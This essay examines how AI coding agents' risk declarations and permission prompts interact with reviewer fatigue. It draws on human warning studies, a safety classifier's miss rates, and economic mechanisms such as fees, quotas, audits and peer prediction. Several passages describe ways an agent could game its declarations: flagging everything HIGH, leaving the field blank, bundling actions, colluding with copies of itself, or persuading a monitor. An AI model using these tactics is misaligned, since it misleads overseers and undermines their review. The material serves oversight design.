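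Researchers had long expected false alarms to weaken people's response to warnings, but by 2009 they had found little evidence of it. That year, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

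Casualties are the most important outcome, but these areas may also differ in ways the analysis could not adjust for, and casualty figures do not show whether the victims heard a warning and dismissed it.

### A road-salting experiment

In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid off when the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer program advised the students whether to salt. The experiment varied how often the program's warnings were false by giving it a different threshold for each group. The table uses the results for 354 participants in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), leaving out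 a control group that received no advice.

| Chance of frost at which the program advised salting | Warnings in 60 nights | Share that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Expected cost of participants' decisions, per night | Trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,056 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,019 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,012 | 2.74 |
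| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,020 | 2.76 |

The group with the most false alarms trusted the program least and made the worst decisions. But fewer false alarms did not always help. Among participants who saw only the advice, those with false-alarm shares of 60% and 64% did not differ significantly in trust, decisions or how closely they followed the program. Participants with a share of 53% trusted the program most, yet agreed with it no more often than people who had never seen its advice. LeClerc suggests that the missed freezes had begun to discourage them from following it.

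This experiment is the best evidence here on how many false alarms people tolerate, but it found no clear limit and tested only false-alarm shares from 53% to 68%. The lowest-cost threshold produced a share of 64%, the same as the honest agent above, which raised 32 false flags out of 50. When harm is severe, even well-chosen warnings are mostly false alarms. With blanket over-declaration, about 99% of the warnings in the earlier examples would be false, far above the range LeClerc tested.

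### Adding a probability to the warning

Half of the advised participants also saw the probability of frost. With the 20% threshold, seeing it lowered the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night. The lowest possible cost was $920. These participants also followed the advice more closely. Their trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though this difference could be due to chance. Raising the threshold to 30% without showing a probability saved only $16 a night.

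The program gave the same advice at a 21% chance of frost as at 51%, but participants who saw the probability could treat the two nights differently. Seeing the probability can also make people too relaxed. In an earlier version of the task, salting was worth the cost once the chance of frost reached 17%. Between about 17% and 23%, participants who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. A reviewer might likewise approve an action with a 2% chance of losing a database, although the potential loss would justify a check. Showing a recommendation beside the probability may help prevent this. LeClerc also tried stating the odds relative to a typical winter night, but on ordinary nights this led to worse decisions than a plain probability.

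None of this shows that people pay attention for longer when they are given a number. The participants made 60 decisions in one sitting and could win a small cash prize, whereas an agent's reviewer may face hundreds of prompts a day while trying to get other work done.

### Overridden drug alerts

For decades, prescribing software has frequently warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Doctors can usually override these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts, mostly pharmacists and physicians, judged between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides to be appropriate. Many overrides were sensible because, for example, the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

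We can learn more about attention from the differences between types of alert. The table shows four types from one of the reviewed studies, which covered outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Clinicians overrode | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
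| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, although the experts thought the kidney alerts usually deserved a response. A habit of dismissing alerts would produce this pattern. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the true ones. But the clinicians may also have disagreed with the experts about kidney risks, or found those alerts more work to follow. Five of the 23 studies examined harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five reported an increase in adverse drug effects.

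Fatigue isn't inevitable, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) tracked an alert about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients with a record of earlier use of such painkillers and 96% of the rest. These totals cover a changing group of clinicians, so they can't show how any one person responded to repeated alerts, but they do show that an alert confined to a small, relevant group of patients can keep its effect for five years.

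### Permission prompts from coding agents

Coding agents ask for permission much more often than most warning systems issue warnings. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Fixed rules about kinds of action trigger these prompts, rather than the agent's declarations, but the reviewer's task is much the same in both cases.

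An approval rate of 97% would be correct if 97% of the commands were harmless, so Anthropic ran a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

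The decline is consistent with fatigue. But more than four in five dangerous commands got through even early in a session, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the failure. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts. They also had little reason to be careful, since they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these prompts.

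The prompts may be part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Someone who sees `python3 setup.py`, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), can't tell what the script will do. People look harder when they have more to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with for reasons other than safety.

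Developers' own accounts are consistent with the test. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

Developers who knew of the dangers didn't review agents' actions more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey wasn't representative and can't establish causes,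 but it gives little reason to hope that warning reviewers about inattention will fix it. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review.

### How approval changes with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's usage data that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Fatigue alone wouldn't explain the extra interruptions. Some users seem to stop approving each step and watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. This can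 suit code that is easy to restore, but it is too late to interrupt the agent once it has deleted a database.

Many users also switch off prompts one type at a time. In Anthropic's data, 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. Permanent permission can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval.

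Asking people to write rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. Salerno and colleagues report that rules people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review. Most of the overreach went ahead because a person explicitly approved it at the time.

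### Replacing the human reader

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have run by default in *auto mode*, in which a language-model classifier checks risky types of action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. Users normally have to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so requests for help are rare enough to stand out.

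The designers still had to choose between misses and false alarms. Anthropic describes a fast first stage that wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one blocks, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Both miss rates come from only 52 real cases. People who dislike false alarms can make a reviewer less sensitive even when repeated false alarms don't affect the reviewer itself.

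In the test with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. This is good evidence that a model need not tire as people do. But a model can still give earlier approvals too much weight. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action before. A long record of approvals could therefore mislead a model that reads it.

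Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's messages, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision. It therefore wouldn't see a risk declaration in those messages. Other designers could show the declaration to a model reviewer, which might keep reading declarations after repeated false alarms had led a person to stop.

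## Ways to make over-declaring cost something

The obvious way to correct a one-sided penalty is to penalize false alarms too, but the operator can't do this for blocked actions because nobody sees how they would have turned out. Economists have studied several methods that depend less on seeing the outcome.

### A fee for each high declaration

Suppose the operator charges the agent a fee *c* for every HIGH, whether or not harm follows, and a penalty *m* for every miss. The agent then declares HIGH when the true risk exceeds *c*/*m*, as in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation rule.

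The fee should equal the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $2 of a person's time and always prevents the harm, which would otherwise cost $200. The agent's penalty for a miss is also $200, converted into points. The table shows the results for the 900 listings, 80 edits and 20 deletions from the earlier examples.

| Fee | Threshold | Actions declared HIGH | Operator's expected cost (reviews plus harm) |
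|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| $0.10 | 0.05% | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| $2 | 1% | 100 | $380 |
| $10 | 5% | 20 | $540 |
| $80 | 40% | 0 | $1,700 |

With a $2 fee, the agent's expected bill equals the operator's expected cost, so the agent minimises both. Any fee between $0.20 and $4 leads to the same declarations here, because the three kinds of action have very different risks.

Real reviewers miss things, and in Anthropic's test only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. At that rate, a $2 review is worth its cost only when the risk is above about 7%, but the agent would still declare HIGH for everything above 1%. The operator can correct this by penalizing the agent for any harm that gets past the reviewer, so that declaring HIGH no longer protects it from the penalty.

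The fee should also account for what the agent already loses by waiting. If it loses the equivalent of $1.50 with each wait, the fee should be 50 cents. Under a proper score there should be no fee, since it would distort an honest declaration just as the value of acting unreviewed does. Training with GRPO would remove the effect of the fee's size, as it does with other penalties, and move the threshold to 50%.

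An agent can also avoid a fee on HIGH by making no valid declaration. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) analyses a similar problem in a proposed insurance contract, under which an agent's operator pays a toll for each action that affects the outside world. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) defines the toll as the action's estimated risk minus that of a safe default fixed in advance, such as saving an email as a draft. A gate runs the action only if the toll fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person.

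Sometimes a model's tool call is so garbled that the software can't read it. If the insurer treats such a call as safe and charges nothing for it, the operator may save money by using an unreliable model. Let μ be the average toll, *V* the value of a successful call and *C* the cost of a failed one. A successful call is worth *V* − μ to the operator and a failed one is worth −*C*, so the operator gains more from failed calls when μ is greater than *V* + *C*. An escalation fee of at least μ − *V* − *C* for each failed call removes this incentive.

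In Chen's sandbox tests, the toll averaged about $7,131. Assuming a success is worth $1,350 and a failure costs $500, an operator loses $5,782 per step with a reliable model and only $500 with one whose calls always fail. A fee above about $5,282 per failed call would make the reliable model the less expensive of the two. The 100% failure rate comes from a pilot of six runs with Kimi-K2.5, and a larger set of runs found 35.6%. At that rate, the operator would lose about $3,900 per step without a fee, still less than with the reliable model, and the break-even fee would be the same.

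The perverse reward in this example comes from setting the toll very cautiously, at about five times the average loss of about $1,350 from a destructive action. If the toll equaled that loss, the operator would break even on a successful call and still lose $500 on a failed one, so it would prefer the reliable model even without a fee.

Chen's charges fall on the operator, who chooses the model, but a trained agent could learn to exploit the same gap. OpenHands records a missing risk level as UNKNOWN. If declaring HIGH incurs a fee and leaving the field blank doesn't, the agent has a reason to leave it blank. The fee should therefore apply to every declaration that triggers a review, including missing and unreadable ones.

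The agent might also put twenty deletions into one script and pay a single fee. Chen describes the reverse: an operator splits $1,000 of refunds into ten parts, each within a toll-free limit of $100. The operator then pays nothing, but would pay $500 under a contract that adds the parts together. Charging for reviews by the minute of the reviewer's time, rather than per declaration, would make bundling less profitable.

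### A quota

An operator can fix the number of HIGH declarations instead of penalizing each one. If the agent must declare exactly 50 of every 1,000 actions HIGH, it has to choose which ones. With a penalty of 20 for a miss, moving a HIGH from a deletion to a listing raises the agent's expected penalty by about 6 points, so it flags all 20 deletions and uses the other 30 declarations on edits. A quota can therefore make the agent rank actions by risk, even under a one-sided penalty that would otherwise lead it to declare every action HIGH.

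The idea comes from *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005). In one example, two people vote on an issue that each may feel weakly or strongly about. If strong feelings count for more, both will always claim them. But if they vote on many issues and may claim strong feelings on only half, each does best by saving the claim for the issues that matter most to them. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that when reports must match the expected frequencies, the share of false reports shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows, without any payments. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected a bound in the paper, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, but the theorem still holds.

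The theorem assumes that the cases are independent and that the designer knows how often each kind occurs. In a week with 120 dangerous actions instead of the usual 50, at least 70 must be declared LOW, and if each of those has a true risk of 30%, they cause 21 harms on average. Chance alone would almost never produce such a week, because the number of dangerous actions would normally vary by only about seven. A more likely cause is a change in the work, such as moving a database, that makes many actions dangerous at once.

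In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculate how much damage a wrong quota can do. If a doctor must prescribe three drugs to 200 patients in fixed proportions, at most 10% can be expected to get the wrong drug. With many patients and a quota that is one percentage point too low for one drug, fewer than 2% get the wrong one.

The error can exceed the shortfall because of what Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". With quotas for LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH, an agent might declare the 70 surplus dangerous actions MEDIUM. If the MEDIUM quota is already full, the agent must then declare 70 medium-risk actions LOW, making 140 false declarations.

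Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no scheme without payments can offer a better guarantee. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) has a more pessimistic result. In its model, designers who know nothing about how the cases vary together gain nothing in the worst case from linking the decisions.

However, an operator who controls an agent's rewards can charge it a kind of payment. The agent could get 50 free HIGH declarations and pay $2 for each additional one. In the bad week it would buy 70 more for $140, because leaving those actions unflagged would cost it an expected $4,200 in penalties at $200 per miss. But in a quiet week with ten dangerous actions, it would still use the other 40 free declarations on actions that don't need them.

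Timing is harder to fix because an AI agent usually has to declare each action as it comes, whereas the agents in Jackson and Sonnenschein's model know all their cases before they report. An AI agent may run out of HIGH declarations before its most dangerous action, or save too many and use them on harmless listings at the end. Holding actions in batches lets the agent rank them properly, but it delays them.

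### Random audits

An auditor can examine a random share of HIGH declarations and penalize the agent for any that its evidence didn't justify. This can discourage over-declaration if the penalty is at least the gain from misreporting divided by the chance of detection.

For example, suppose HIGH means a risk above 20% and the agent loses 20 points for a miss. An agent that declares HIGH for an action with a 10% risk avoids an expected penalty of 2 points. If the operator audits 10% of HIGH declarations and always recognises an inflated one, the penalty for inflating must be at least 2/0.1 = 20 points to cancel that gain. With a penalty of 15, the agent would lose 1.5 points on average and still gain 0.5 overall. If auditors recognised only half the inflated declarations, the chance of detection would fall to 5% and the penalty would have to be at least 40.

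A smaller penalty can deter blatant exaggeration. Declaring HIGH for a directory listing with a 0.1% risk gains the agent only 0.02 points, so at the same audit rate a penalty of 0.2 is enough.

Chen applies the formula to operators who misstate which model they use. A lie worth $200 with a 30% chance of detection requires a penalty of about $667, and no penalty can deter a profitable lie that nobody can detect. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies loan applicants who can either earn a credential or lie about their assets. In its example, earning the credential costs 0.6, while lying costs 0.2 plus twice the chance of detection. Lying therefore costs less than the credential when the chance of detection is 5% (0.3) but more when it is 40% (1.0), so at 40% applicants earn the credential. An AI agent has a similar choice between calling an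 action dangerous and doing the work to find out whether it is.

Checking reports costs money, a problem economists call *costly verification*. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) explains the usual argument for heavy fines and few checks. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection deters as much as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance, but the second requires fewer inspections. The argument weakens when people dislike risk, because a rare, huge fine then harms them more.

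A trained agent that maximises its average reward has no such dislike, but it must encounter the penalty to learn from it. With audits of one HIGH declaration in 1,000, the example requires a penalty of 2,000, which the agent might meet only a few times in training. More frequent audits also become cheaper once they deter over-declaring. At $10 an audit and a 10% audit rate, audits cost the operator $1,000 if the agent flags all 1,000 actions, but $20 if it flags only the 20 deletions.

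Audits can also punish honest mistakes and correct warnings. If an auditor wrongly condemns 10% of justified HIGH declarations, an honest agent loses an average of 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.2 points per HIGH declaration. This is much less than the 6 points it expects to lose by declaring a deletion LOW. But if a cautious operator raises the penalty to 1,000, the average loss from an honest HIGH rises to 10 points, and the agent stops warning about deletions.

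Ebrahimi and Franceschetti similarly conclude that, because audits sometimes accuse honest people, the best audit intensity is the lowest that deters gaming. They also find that a firm prefers severe penalties and few checks if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks.

The auditor should judge a declaration by the evidence the agent had, because a correct warning about a 30% risk is followed by no harm 70% of the time. Law makes a comparable distinction between strict liability, which makes people pay for any harm they cause, and fault-based liability, which makes them pay only if they took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell note that fault-based liability requires more information, since someone has to determine what proper care would have been, and that mistakes in applying it can lead people to take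 excessive precautions. An agent that fears a mistaken audit would instead understate its risks. Operators can limit this by having several assessors judge the evidence without seeing the declaration, and by penalizing the agent only when they agree that the risk was far below the declared level.

### A lower penalty for admitting a mistake

Fewer audits are needed if agents admit some of their own misreports. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider people who cause harm and can either report it for a reduced fine or stay silent and risk the full one. They report if the reduced fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Deterrence stays the same because a violator expects to pay as much either way, but the authority no longer has to examine those who report.

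Applied to over-declaration, the scheme would let an agent admit after an action that its HIGH had been unjustified. With a 10% audit rate and a penalty of 20 points, an agent that stays silent about a clearly inflated declaration loses 2 points on average, so it would admit the inflation if the penalty for admitting were 2 points or slightly less. If 500 of 1,000 HIGH declarations were inflated and the agent admitted them all, the operator would need 50 audits instead of 100. If only ten were inflated, the operator would save just one audit.

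In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, people who have done nothing wrong never report themselves, because examinations are always accurate. If examinations can be wrong, some innocent people may report themselves too. Let *g* be the chance that an auditor would judge a particular declaration excessive. An agent that stays silent then loses 2*g* points on average, so it admits to over-declaring whenever the charge for admitting is lower than that. With a charge of 1 point, it admits when *g* is above 50%. If auditors wrongly judge 10% of justified declarations excessive, a charge below 0.2 points leads the agent to disown even justified ones.

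Removing the penalty for admitted exaggeration would be worse still, because the agent could declare everything HIGH, avoid every miss penalty and then admit to exaggerating. The penalty must therefore stay well above zero. In OpenAI's confession training, by contrast, the model keeps the reward from cheating and gets more for admitting it. The operator can also ask the agent to name the evidence that made the action safe, so that an auditor can quickly reject a false admission.

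### Comparing independent reports

If a reviewer blocks a payment and nobody can say later whether it would have done harm, the operator can still compare the agent's declaration with those of other agents. Rewarding simple agreement would be a mistake, because agents that call everything HIGH always agree. *Peer prediction* instead rewards a report for helping to predict another agent's report. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the score is

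ln P(peer's report, given the agent's report) − ln P(peer's report).

To apply this to risk levels, suppose two agents each consider 50 of 1,000 actions dangerous. When one considers an action dangerous, the other agrees 60% of the time. If both report honestly, the scores are as follows.

| The agent declares | Peer declares HIGH | Peer declares LOW |
|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 2.48 | −0.86 |
| LOW | −0.86 | 0.03 |

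An agent that considers an action safe expects 0.01 points for declaring LOW and −0.79 for declaring HIGH, because its peer will probably declare LOW. If it considers the action dangerous, it expects 1.14 points for HIGH and −0.51 for LOW. Honest reporting earns each agent about 68 points over the 1,000 actions.

If both agents switch to declaring everything HIGH, their reports no longer help to predict anything. The score then falls to zero, but only if the operator recalculates the probabilities from the agents' current behaviour. With the old table, each agent would earn 2.48 points per action, or more than 2,400 in total.

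The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks each participant to forecast how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the participants predicted. If they expect 5% to call an action HIGH and 30% do, HIGH earns ln(30/5), or about 1.8 points, and LOW loses 0.3. If everyone says HIGH and everyone expects it, HIGH earns nothing. The original method suits large groups, so it would be hard to use with two or three agents.

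Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on language models, but with questions rather than risk declarations. The participants were four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive. A smaller model, called the expert, estimated how likely one participant's answer was with and without seeing another's. Qiu and colleagues used scores based on these estimates to retrain a model they had previously trained to give deceptive answers. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and no answer key.

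Peer prediction doesn't always work this well. The scores' correlation with correct answers was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across categories of mathematics questions but 0.02 in the humanities. Judging whether an email will cause trouble is probably more like answering a humanities question than a mathematics one.

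Collusion is a greater danger. The paper's theorems cover one deceptive participant among honest ones. When two or three of the four copies were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, deception scored higher than honesty. With a much smaller expert, honesty still scored higher in most comparisons, so this failure isn't inevitable. But copies of one agent can all learn to declare HIGH without conspiring if they train on the same one-sided penalty.

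Agents can also do well by following a crude rule. If both agents in the example flag exactly the 50 commands that contain `rm`, each can predict the other perfectly and earns about 199 points, nearly three times what it would earn by judging each command honestly.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because their errors can overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if errors were random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs, in a small sample, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models also share confident errors.

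Forecasting is closer to declaring risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probabilities from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces error variance by only about 15%, versus 67% for three independent forecasters.

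An agent that shares an error with other models isn't necessarily dishonest. If every model believes that clearing a cache is dangerous, an agent that says so is reporting its belief, and comparing it with the other models can't reveal that the belief is wrong. An operator can check for shared errors by mixing in actions whose risk it already knows, such as ordinary directory listings and deletions it has tested in a sandbox. It can also use disagreement between models to help choose which declarations to audit, so that a wrong comparison wastes an audit instead of teaching the agent to misreport.

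### True warnings that a price would silence

All these methods can discourage an agent from giving a correct warning. With the $2 fee, the agent gives no warning about the 900 listings, and on average 0.9 of them do harm, at a cost of $180. Reviewing all of them would cost $1,800, so the operator is better off without those warnings.

Reviewers can also miss dangerous actions when warnings are free. In the earlier example, a reviewer with time for 50 checks found 18 dangerous actions when the agent flagged honestly, but only one when it flagged everything. Even if a fee made the agent withhold half of its true warnings, the reviewer would still find nine. This argument depends on the reviewer's time being scarce. If reviewers had nothing else to do, the right fee would be close to zero.

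The objection is much stronger for rare disasters. An action with a 0.5% chance of destroying a $1 million database has an expected harm of $5,000, so a $2 review is plainly worthwhile. But if the agent's penalty is $200 for any miss, its expected penalty for staying silent is $1, and it saves money by not paying the fee. A penalty proportional to the damage would correct this in theory, but training may contain no such disaster, and an enormous penalty can dominate everything else the agent learns.

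An operator can therefore waive the fee for actions that could do irreversible damage, or send those actions to review regardless of what the agent declares. Software should identify these actions by the command used or the system affected, because an agent that could claim the waiver itself would have another way to over-declare without a fee. The agent may declare every exempt action HIGH, but that matters less if the operator would review them all anyway.

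A fee can also discourage useful warnings from an agent that underestimates risk, and Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate the risk of their own actions. If an agent believes each risk is half its true size, the $2 fee keeps it from flagging anything below a true risk of 2%, although review is worthwhile from 1%. Halving the fee would restore the right threshold, but the operator must first measure the bias. To tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk with error rates of 5%, the operator would need to see the outcomes of about 1,500 similar actions.
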